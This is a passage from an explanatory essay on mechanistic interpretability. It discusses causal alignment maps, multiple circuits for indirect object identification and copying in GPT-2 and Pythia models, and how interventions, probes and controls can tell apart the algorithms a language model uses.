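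They first tested these maps on MLPs trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the two variables were present only earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also gave an IIA above 80% on MLPs with random weights.

IIA stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm, since other tests indicated that the network did preserve the identity of the first object. The theorem's guarantee can therefore matter little in practice if the required map is too complicated to learn.

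One test used indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second part of the sentence begins with the first name or the second. In "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", the second part begins with the second name, "Tom", so the algorithm answers with the first, "Anna". Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, which could not do the task.

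These models do not meet the theorem's last condition, so the result is experimental and not covered by the proof. The result is possible because IIA measures only what happens after a swap. Without a swap, a random model still gives its usual wrong answers. During a swap, the trained map determines which activations the model continues from. The map, rather than the model, has learned the task, so it can produce activations that lead to the right name.

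Perfect IIA with a flexible enough map is therefore no evidence that a network uses the proposed algorithm. Researchers could forbid such maps, but then they might miss variables that the network encodes in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most common solution is to allow only linear maps. Researchers justify this by the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information along directions in activation space, so weighted sums are enough to recover it. With this restriction, a proposed algorithm can fail the test. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training and approached 100% only at the end, whereas that of an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect throughout.

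Restricting the maps to linear ones is justified only as far as the linear representation hypothesis is true. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks, from arithmetic to sentiment analysis, on which researchers have found variables with linear maps. They knew of no pretrained large language model shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly. But most of these studies looked only for linear representations, so they could not have found any other kind. Smaller networks provide counterexamples. Some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, and add the results together. Recovering a symbol from this sum requires accounting for the magnitudes of the others, which a linear map cannot do.

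Linear maps can also do some of the task themselves, since their IIA sometimes exceeded the language model's accuracy. Allowing only linear maps means that not every algorithm matches every network, but several algorithms can still match the same one. In the small XOR network, each of the twelve perfect mappings assigned every variable to a single neuron, so this restriction would have kept all twelve.

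### Weighing complexity and testing new inputs

Researchers could penalize complex maps rather than forbid them. Before training, the larger Pythia model needed a map with many layers to reach perfect IIA, but later in training one or two layers were enough. Comparing IIA across maps of increasing complexity can therefore distinguish the trained network from the untrained one, even when both reach a perfect score with a complex enough map.

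This requires a measure of complexity and a rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Without such a rule, if a linear map reaches 92% accuracy for one algorithm and a four-layer map reaches 99% for another, nobody can tell which algorithm has better support. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, because a powerful probe can itself learn to compute a property. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or choosing the probe that allows the shortest total description of the data. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate never produced an agreed solution, and they don't offer one for alignment maps.

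Testing a map on new inputs may be a better safeguard. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it contains a separate entry for every swap and is useless for any input not listed. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names. It would have passed a test that used only those names, but its IIA was low on sentences with other names.

How much this test excludes depends on how new the inputs are. The maps that reached 100% on untrained models also worked on unseen test sentences, because the same names appeared in the training and test sets. Failure on new names is not conclusive either. The network might process familiar and unfamiliar names by different mechanisms, so a map that is correct for familiar names would fail on new ones. The map may also have had too few examples to learn from. Requiring generalisation therefore assumes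 that researchers know which inputs the network should process by the same mechanism.

### Requiring variables to represent something

Geiger and colleagues ask what it means for a system to carry out a computation. In their account, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. Anyone who claims that a network implements the equality algorithm must therefore also say whether the translation may be any function, only a linear one, or something in between.

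They illustrate the choice with a small circuit. One part, D₁, is 1 if the first two objects are the same. Another part, D₂, uses all four objects to compute the final answer in one step, with 1 for yes. No single part computes B₂, but one can recover it by comparing D₁ with D₂, since the last two objects are the same exactly when D₁ = D₂. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₂ is 1.

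This translation is reversible, and with it the circuit satisfies the definition of causal abstraction. But to change B₁ without changing B₂, an experimenter has to fix D₁ and also replace the rule that sets D₂. Geiger and colleagues ask whether a circuit that requires such indirect interventions should count as implementing the algorithm. Allowing only linear translations would exclude this one, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ is 1 whenever they are equal and 0 whenever they differ.

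One way to limit the translations is to require that the algorithm's variables correspond to representations in the network. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property:

- The part carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to do the task.
- The part can misrepresent the property.

The untrained Pythia models fail the second criterion because they do not do the task. The criteria also explain why a map that contains a list of answers is not enough. Such a map shows that the activations contain information about the input, but not that the network uses it as the algorithm describes.

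The second criterion is harder to apply to a network that does solve the task. Researchers usually find out what a network uses by intervening on it, but they need a map before they can intervene on a variable. Geiger and colleagues accept that what an internal state represents depends partly on its role in the algorithm the system implements, and they warn that loose rules for maps can lead to too many claims about representation. Researchers who want to use representation to choose among maps therefore need evidence of representation that does not come from the maps themselves.

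The third criterion also affects whether an error counts as a misrepresentation. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as the same and gives a wrong answer. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, and according to this algorithm the network makes no mistake in its intermediate step. Researchers can call the error a misrepresentation only if they prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction, which would justify the preference if true.

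## Several circuits for one task in a language model

A computer can check every possible circuit in a network with six hidden neurons, but a language model has far too many to check, so researchers use search methods that return one circuit at a time. If they stop after the first, they can't tell whether a very different circuit would have passed the same tests.

### The first circuit for indirect objects

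Much of this research uses indirect object identification, the task of predicting the name "Anna" at the end of a sentence in which Tom hands the bill to Anna. Wang and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and described a circuit for it in the smallest GPT-2 model. In their account, some attention heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others direct attention away from "Tom", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), count the study among the first to work out almost completely how a model produces a behaviour.

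Wang and colleagues also found backup heads. When they ablated the main name movers, other heads that had previously done little started to copy the name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation when they removed an important head or a whole layer. They named it the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Such compensation distorts importance scores. Suppose the name movers contribute 3 points to a lead of 4 for "Anna", and the backup heads contribute nothing. If the backup heads supply 2 points once the name movers are removed, the lead falls only to 3, and the name movers get an importance score of 1 instead of 3. But a backup head takes over only one step, so finding one doesn't show that the model has a second algorithm.

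### Two subnetworks with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives to a whole circuit. They treated GPT-2 as a graph in which each head or MLP has connections to the later components that receive its output, about 32,500 connections in all. Their search leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to choose which connections to keep. It minimises

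L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalises keeping many connections. The completeness term adds a penalty if the connections left out can still do the task, and the overlap term penalises reusing connections selected in an earlier search. Each λ sets the weight of its term. Qian and Pehlevan used a similar penalty to train new networks that solved a task differently, whereas here the network stays the same and only its description changes.

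To test a subnetwork, Chen and colleagues set everything that the other connections carry to zero. This is stricter than filling the rest of the model with activations from a corrupted run, which still contain much of the original information. They call a subnetwork that works under these conditions a sheaf. On the indirect object task, the search found two:

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
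| Connections kept | 1,158 (3.56%) | 1,289 (3.97%) |
| Accuracy of the subnetwork alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

An answer counts as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the other, so guessing would give 50%. The subnetworks share 96 of the 2,351 connections that belong to at least one of them, an intersection over union of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, or 1.9%. The real overlap is about twice that, though still very small.

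The search also found pairs of subnetworks for eight other benchmarks, most of them on grammar. Their accuracies ranged from 91.3% to 100%, and the overlap in connections within each pair ranged from 5.1% to 11%. The overlap in heads and MLPs was much higher, so the paired subnetworks differ mainly in how information passes between components and less in which components they use.

### Twenty searches and three connections

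Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times on the indirect object task. The subnetworks had 929 connections on average and got 99.6% of the sentences right. Together they used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20. When the search was run 20 times from different random starts without the overlap penalty, the subnetworks still had only 20 connections in common, so the penalty is not the main source of the variety.

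The repeated searches do return to a common core, although it is tiny compared with the subnetworks. Chen and colleagues conclude that they do not, but 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 connections rather than 7,382. The 11 common connections also reach more than 90% accuracy by themselves.

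Chen and colleagues tested smaller and smaller parts of this core and found three connections that reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. The connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. This chain supplies the information that the head passes on, but not the information it normally uses to choose positions in the sentence. The head presumably has to weight every position equally, so "Tom" counts twice in the mixture and "Anna" once. If the head then lowers each name's score in proportion to its share of the mixture, "Anna" ends up with the higher score. This procedure would differ from the one that Wang and colleagues described, but it would exist only because the experimenters had removed the head's other inputs.

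In the otherwise complete model, removing any one of the three connections leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. This is well below chance, so the damaged model tends to choose the wrong name. Removing one connection already breaks the chain, so the drop from removing a second must involve other routes through the same connections.

Chen and colleagues also searched for subnetworks that used none of the three connections. On the full task, they found none with more than 80% accuracy. When they split the sentences by whether the recipient is mentioned first or second, they found sparse subnetworks that worked well on each group, and they conclude that the three connections are not essential. But this split makes the task easier, because a subnetwork can then solve it by copying the name in a fixed position. The result shows that each half of the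 task can be solved without the three connections, but not that the whole task can.

### Why alternatives should exist

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. Suppose four connections add 5, 2, 4 and 3 points to the lead for "Anna". The first two add up to 7, and so do the last two, so two subnetworks that share no connections can produce the same lead. A large model has so many subsets of connections that some of their sums must be nearly equal.

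To make this precise, take all subnetworks with n connections, and let D be the number of scores to reproduce across the test sentences. If no connection changes a score by more than B, each subnetwork's total contribution to a score lies between −nB and nB. Dividing these ranges into steps of size δ gives at most

K = (⌈2nB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

cells, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If there are more than K subnetworks, at least two must fall into the same cell, so their contributions to each score differ by at most δ. With a stronger condition on the number of subnetworks, at least one such pair also has little overlap. A small difference in the scores doesn't change an answer that has a large enough lead.

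There are about 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,500 connections. If each score is rounded to one of about a thousand values, then with up to roughly 640 scores there are more subnetworks than possible combinations of scores, so at least two subnetworks must match on every score. The limit is lower if the two must also have little overlap. Alternatives may still exist for larger test sets, but counting alone doesn't prove it.

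The proof also assumes that the connections' contributions add up, apart from a small error. This is more plausible when a few connections are missing than when 96% of them are. The counting shows only that two subnetworks agree with each other, not that they agree with the full model. Contributions of 5 and −6 add up to −1, as do 3 and −4, so both pairs would give "Tom" even if another contribution of 20 made the full model output "Anna". Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the subnetworks' scores stay close to the full model's. Their experiments, rather than the proof, provide the evidence that accurate alternatives exist in GPT-2.

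### From the isolated subnetwork to the intact model

If a subnetwork does the task alone, its connections are sufficient when the rest carry zeros. Chen and colleagues also claim that the alternative subnetworks, unlike backup heads, are already active during normal operation, but their results make this doubtful. Removing subnetwork A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, along with about 30,000 others. If B normally did the task independently of A, B should still work after A is removed, but accuracy falls to 46.2%.

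Both subnetworks may depend on the 96 connections they share, or B may work only when the other connections carry zeros, because their signals otherwise interfere with it. Removing only the connections in A that B doesn't share would help distinguish these possibilities. In either case, A and B are not two independent mechanisms. The search also favours subnetworks whose removal causes failure, so it may have selected A partly because the rest of the model can't work without it.

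Finding several circuits is compatible with at least three accounts of the intact model, which make different predictions:

| Account | What happens in the intact model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several parts can carry out the same step | Removing one part does little harm, but removing all of them does |
| Parallel procedures | Different procedures run at the same time and affect the answer | Changing an intermediate result of one procedure changes the answer as that procedure predicts |
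| Artefact of the method | The search or the ablation creates the difference between circuits | The differences depend on the settings, or disappear under a stricter test |

Some of the variety is an artefact of the search method. ACDC, a widely used method, goes through the connections one by one and drops those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC examined the heads within each layer, which doesn't affect what the model computes, and got different circuits. How much the circuits differed also depended on the kind of ablation. With corrupted activations, the circuits had 353 connections on average, of which 174 appeared every time, while with zeros they had 2,195, of which only 302 appeared every time.

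A stricter criterion also made the circuits more alike. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits selected for choosing correctly between the two names with circuits selected for reproducing the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% under the first criterion and 34% under the second. Many alternatives therefore match the model's choice between "Anna" and "Tom" without matching the rest of its prediction.

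### Different circuits for the same copying mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether structurally different circuits compute different things, using a task in which a model copies a word from earlier in a sequence. The model receives five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers ran ACDC three times, each time with new sequences, for each of four bands of word frequency and a mixture of all four. They did this in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

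Circuits for words in the same frequency band differed almost as much as circuits for words in different bands, so most of the variation had nothing to do with how common the words were. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. In the smallest, it was 79.5% and 76.3%.

The researchers next took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared only in the circuits for one condition. If the added connections were specialised, they should help mainly with words from that condition. The measure was

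transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the connections' own condition

For example, if the connections found only for rare words raised accuracy by 20 points on rare words and by 18 points on other words, the transfer efficiency would be 90%. Measured efficiency ranged from 81.4% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between frequency bands also indicated that the models use interchangeable representations across bands.

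This negative result is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy from the sequence, and the other was to ignore it and answer from memorised pairs of tokens. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

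The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of sequences with common words right, but circuits for common words got only 71.7% right with rarer words. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Good transfer can't prove that two circuits use the same algorithm, since different copying algorithms could both work for every word. The shared connections and the swaps of internal states are better evidence for a single mechanism.

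Chen and colleagues' subnetworks overlap far less than these circuits, partly because the search penalised overlap. The subnetworks' accuracies and connections don't show whether they use different algorithms. To find out, one would have to identify intermediate results, such as which name occurs twice, and test whether A and B use those results in the same way.

### The same components for different tasks

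Overlap between circuits is also an unreliable sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including indirect objects, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components that seemed most important as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

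They measured consistency as the average share of an individual circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by removing circuits:

specificity gap = loss of accuracy after removing the task's own circuit − average loss after removing another task's circuit

They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. The two numbers in each cell come from two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

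| Units | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6%; 78.4% | 0.7; 5.4 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9%; 4.5% | 29.4; 26.8 percentage points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were much the same for every example of a task, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. These may perform general computations that almost any task requires. Even addition and science questions shared many components, although a model would presumably not answer them with the same algorithm.

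Neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's neurons usually harmed that task much more than others, but most of the important neurons differed from one example to the next. The algorithm may still have been the same, because a procedure for addition could use different neurons for different numbers, just as a person who looks up sums in a table uses different entries.

The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. When EAP-IG and RelP were applied to the same task, the circuits of heads and MLPs they found overlapped by 23% on average. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. A researcher comparing circuits from two studies could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

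The indirect object task was an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing its circuit left accuracy unchanged. Other neurons may have replaced the missing ones, or MLP neurons may matter little for this task, as the original circuit in GPT-2 consisted only of attention heads.

### All the subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers can't examine every subset of a language model's neurons, but they can examine every subset of a small group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this with questions that require two steps. For example, to answer who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the model must first identify the main character, Simba, and then name the killer, Scar.

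Yavuz ran the models on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and saved the activations. He then patched the saved values into 12 selected neurons while the model answered the full question. Before patching, "Scar" scored higher than "Simba" by m₀, so patching had to reduce this lead by more than m₀ to flip the answer to "Simba".

For each question, Yavuz tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. The study used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and 10 or 11 questions per model, chosen from 20 because the model could answer them.

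| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Of these, questions on which two disjoint subsets each flipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Much of the selected group was therefore unnecessary, and on many questions no single neuron was in every successful subset.

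Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this analysis exploratory, since he chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results and the questions also differed in other ways. The sample is small, and many of the questions are repeated across all three models.

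Simple addition could explain the pattern without two mechanisms. Suppose each of four neurons reduces the lead by 2 points. If the lead is 3, any two neurons can flip the answer, so two disjoint pairs can each flip it. If the lead is 5, it takes three neurons, and any two groups of three share at least two. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did roughly add up, although subsets usually had less effect than the sum of their members' separate effects.

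The experiment shows which neurons can change an answer, but these may not be the neurons that normally produce it. Patching from a different two-step question also reduced the lead considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by the scores and did not have the models write out answers to check them. Finding no disjoint subsets does not show that a group is unique, because other subsets might exist outside the 12 selected neurons.

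### Parallel procedures in normal operation

Researchers found better evidence for different procedures in the same model by tracing intermediate results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its MLPs with 30 million features, artificial units that are often easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced which features affected one another on a particular prompt and tested the results by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

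When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model reached "Austin" partly in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, and partly by a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This supports the two-step procedure more directly than a subnetwork's accuracy could, because it shows that changing the intermediate result changes the answer accordingly.

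The same model also appears to split up addition. According to the summary of the findings in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), one pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. For 46 + 39, if the first pathway narrows the answer to the eighties and the second determines that it ends in 5, the answer must be 85. An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table, responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favouring answers that end in 5.

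Each pathway determines only part of the answer, so neither is a spare copy of the other. Losing the last-digit pathway should produce answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit, while losing the other should produce answers that end in the right digit but may be far too large or too small. A backup head, by contrast, should preserve the answer when the main head is lost.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. The features also reproduce the model's activity imperfectly. The examples therefore show that a model can run procedures in parallel, but not how often it does.

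*Modular Arithmetic*, a later paper by other researchers, divides addition differently. It presents evidence from a range of models that different groups of MLP neurons produce different digits of the answer in parallel. (The title refers to these separate modules, not to clock arithmetic.) For 46 + 39, one group would produce the 8 and another the 5. The tens group must still account for the carried 1, so it can't work from the 4 and the 3 alone.

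*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, finds that Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its positions on several circles, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. Each circle encodes the number's remainder for a different modulus, and one layer adds the positions on each circle separately, in parallel. For 46 + 39, it would get 0 + 1 = 1 modulo 2, 1 + 4 = 0 modulo 5, and 6 + 9 = 5 modulo 10. A larger circle, for remainders modulo 100, gives the sum less precisely.

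The remainder modulo 10 already determines the remainders modulo 2 and 5, so the smaller circles are mathematically redundant. Goodfire suggests that they help distinguish neighbouring numbers when positions on the larger circles are imprecise. A rough position on the large circle and an exact remainder modulo 10 would also give the size and last digit that the two pathways in Claude appear to compute. The two accounts may therefore describe similar computations at different levels of detail, but this is a guess because they come from different models and methods.

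The same layer in Llama also helps with dates. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months as an analyst might have expected. When Goodfire changed the sum inside the network, the month in the answer changed too. However, Goodfire had to make the activity on the circles many times stronger than normal to get this effect, and it describes its account as incomplete.

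## How to find out which algorithm a model uses

An experiment can support one algorithm over another only if the two would lead to different results. Researchers should therefore start with at least two algorithms that could solve the task, work out where their results would differ, and test there. The algorithms may differ in their errors on unusual inputs, their intermediate values, their response to an intervention, or the computation they need as the inputs grow. Researchers should also decide before the test which result would count against which algorithm.

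### How much evidence it takes

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many experiments researchers need to establish a claim about a mechanism. In the simplest case there are two algorithms, A and B, and one experiment with two possible outcomes. Let p be the probability of a particular outcome if the model uses A, and q its probability if the model uses B. If the model does use A, each trial provides on average

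D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

units of evidence against B. A test that wrongly accepts A with probability at most α then needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average.

Suppose α is 5%. If A predicts the outcome in 80% of trials and B predicts it in 5%, the minimum is about 1.6 trials. If the predictions are 55% and 50%, it is about 600. If they are equal, D is zero and no number of trials can distinguish A from B. When a claim has many possible rivals, the one hardest to distinguish from the truth determines how many trials are needed. Researchers who leave that rival off their list will overestimate the strength of their evidence.

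He and colleagues give an example in which D is zero for behaviour. They compare a one-way chain of units with a network of four noisy units connected in loops. At a certain delay, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input, so nobody can tell them apart by their answers at that delay. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

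### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A language model can complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in at least two ways. It can first find the state, Texas, and then look up its capital. Or it can recall Austin directly, from a stored link between Dallas and Austin. The two algorithms make different predictions:

| Test | State first | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|
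| Errors: the model gives the wrong capital when asked about Texas itself | The same wrong answer for Dallas, Houston and El Paso | Possibly the right answer for any of these cities |
| Intermediate values | "Texas" appears inside the model before "Austin" | "Austin" can appear without "Texas" |
| Swapping Texas for California | Sacramento | Austin |
| Cost: 20 questions about the states of 1,000 cities in 50 states | 2,000 stored facts | 20,000 stored facts |

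The state-first algorithm needs 1,000 facts to link cities to states and another 1,000 about the states (20 for each of the 50), whereas direct recall needs a separate fact for every city and question. But the state-first algorithm must do its lookups one after another, which takes more layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports such layer-by-layer lookups on questions with up to four steps. The researchers tested this by changing the result of one step at a time while keeping the others the same.

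The swap is the most direct test. As described earlier, it made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", which direct recall alone cannot explain. But the experimenter has to swap only the state. Replacing all the activations at "Dallas" with those from a prompt about Los Angeles should give "Sacramento" under both algorithms, because this also changes the city.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tried to isolate the intermediate step in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The prompts asked for the capital of a city's country without naming the country. Shalev Merin found 24 directions in activation space that distinguish 25 countries, and removed from them whatever the city's name alone could supply. Replacing only the remaining part of the activations at the city's name with the same part from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's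 capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Replacing the part that came from the name had no effect, and neither did taking the replacement from another city in the same country.

This is good evidence that the model uses something more than the city's name, but it doesn't rule out direct recall. Every country in the experiment has one capital, so directions that distinguish the countries also distinguish their capitals. A model that recalled the capital as soon as it reached the city's name could produce the same result. One could test this by repeating the swap with a question about the country's currency. The currency in the answer should change if the directions represent the country, but not if they represent only the capital.

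*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested one kind of intervention on different questions in a model that takes both images and text. Given a Canadian flag, the model had to name the capital and the region that contains it. Altering the internal components related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", even though the flag and the question stayed the same. The same kind of change failed on a question about the code of an airport serving the capital. The model may find airport codes in a different way, or the intervention may have been too weak.

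### What a mixed result could mean

A model may run both algorithms at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently does. Suppose the state-first route adds 4 points to the score for "Austin" and direct recall adds 2. After the swap, "Sacramento" has 4 points and "Austin" has 2, so the answer changes even though direct recall is still working. If the contributions were 2 and 4 instead, the answer would remain "Austin" and a researcher might conclude that the model never looks up the state. Recording both cities' scores, not just the answer, reveals both routes in either case.

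A model may also use different algorithms for different questions, and averaging over the questions would hide the difference. *MicroLens* (2026) examined Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with tools that translate intermediate activations into the words they make more likely. At the last position in the Dallas prompt, "Texas" appeared at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26, the order expected from the state-first algorithm. But on questions about cities elsewhere in the world, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, as expected from direct recall.

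The intervention itself causes some mixed results. In Shalev Merin's experiment, even replacing all the activations at the city's name changed the answer in only 85% of pairs. The 79% for the country directions is therefore close to the most that any swap at that position could achieve, so the remaining 21% is not evidence of direct recall. In one of the swaps in *MicroLens*, the model named a state instead of that state's capital, which neither algorithm predicts. The swap may have come too late for the second lookup, so the new state went straight to the output.

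### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe that finds "Texas" in the activations shows only that they contain enough information to identify the state. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations at one place in the model, W and b are weights fitted by the researcher, and g turns the result into a prediction. Nothing in the formula depends on what the rest of the model does with h. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing. The activations may also still identify the city, in which case the probe can learn for itself which cities are in Texas.

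Shalev Merin's experiment shows the difference. At the last position in the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing all the activations at that position, at any tested layer up to the twentieth, did not change the answer. The model was using the country at an earlier position, the city's name. The order in which words appeared in *MicroLens* is weaker evidence than a successful swap because it also comes from the last position.

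Information can also become readable many layers before it affects a model's behaviour. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe worked best at layer 8 for detecting how expert a model's conversation partner was, but changing this information affected the model's behaviour only from about layer 36. The study used one model and variations on 28 artificial conversations, so the gap may differ for other models or conversations.

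The opposite happens too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count at those positions, but the activations there no longer influenced the answer.

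A failed probe is weak evidence that a variable is missing. Shalev Merin changed one digit in a question and left everything else the same. An ordinary probe at the end of the prompt identified the digit only 12–27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A probe that used the differences between versions of the same question averaged 79–88% in three of the four models. The digit had left a trace that was hard to find among everything else that varies between questions. Even an irrelevant colour word left such a trace.

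Probes are still useful for choosing where to intervene. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with those that most affected a model's choice between true and false. Ablating features that were in both groups changed the model's answer much more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

### Controls with matching content

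An intervention can change a model's answer without affecting the variable the researcher is studying. As a control, researchers usually intervene on randomly chosen neurons too. If those interventions have little effect, the selected neurons must influence the answer more than most neurons do, but they may not encode the variable.

Yavuz found a case of this in Qwen3-0.6B, using ten two-choice questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the lead of the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also passed other common checks: their individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing them reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

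Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions. This is resampling ablation used as a content-matched control, since only the question behind the values changes. If the neurons carried information about Paris, values from a question about Stockholm should have interfered with the answer, but the lead hardly changed. The neurons' activations were almost the same on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. The answer depended on this nearly constant signal, which zeroing removed, so the effect of zeroing did not show where the model stores the answer.

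The same control gave a different result for two-step questions such as the one about *The Lion King*. In Qwen3-1.7B, inserting values from another question did about as much damage as zeroing the neurons, so their activity did depend on the question. This doesn't establish that the neurons represent the intermediate answer. For the Dallas question, a complete set of controls would include swapping in Texas from a question about Houston, which should leave the answer as "Austin", and making an equally large change in a random direction, which should not produce "Sacramento".

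### Proving an explanation from the weights

Interventions test a sample of inputs, but for small networks, researchers can sometimes use an explanation to prove something about every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these "compact proofs" as a way to assess how accurate and how simple an explanation is. A correct explanation should let researchers guarantee the network's performance with less computation than running it on every input.

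Wu and colleagues obtained their guarantees for networks that multiply permutations of five objects in this way. Their program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead, given how far its weights depart from the ideal.
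4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 5 and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the right answer still leads by at least 2. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, because the program measures the distance between the idealised network and the real one.

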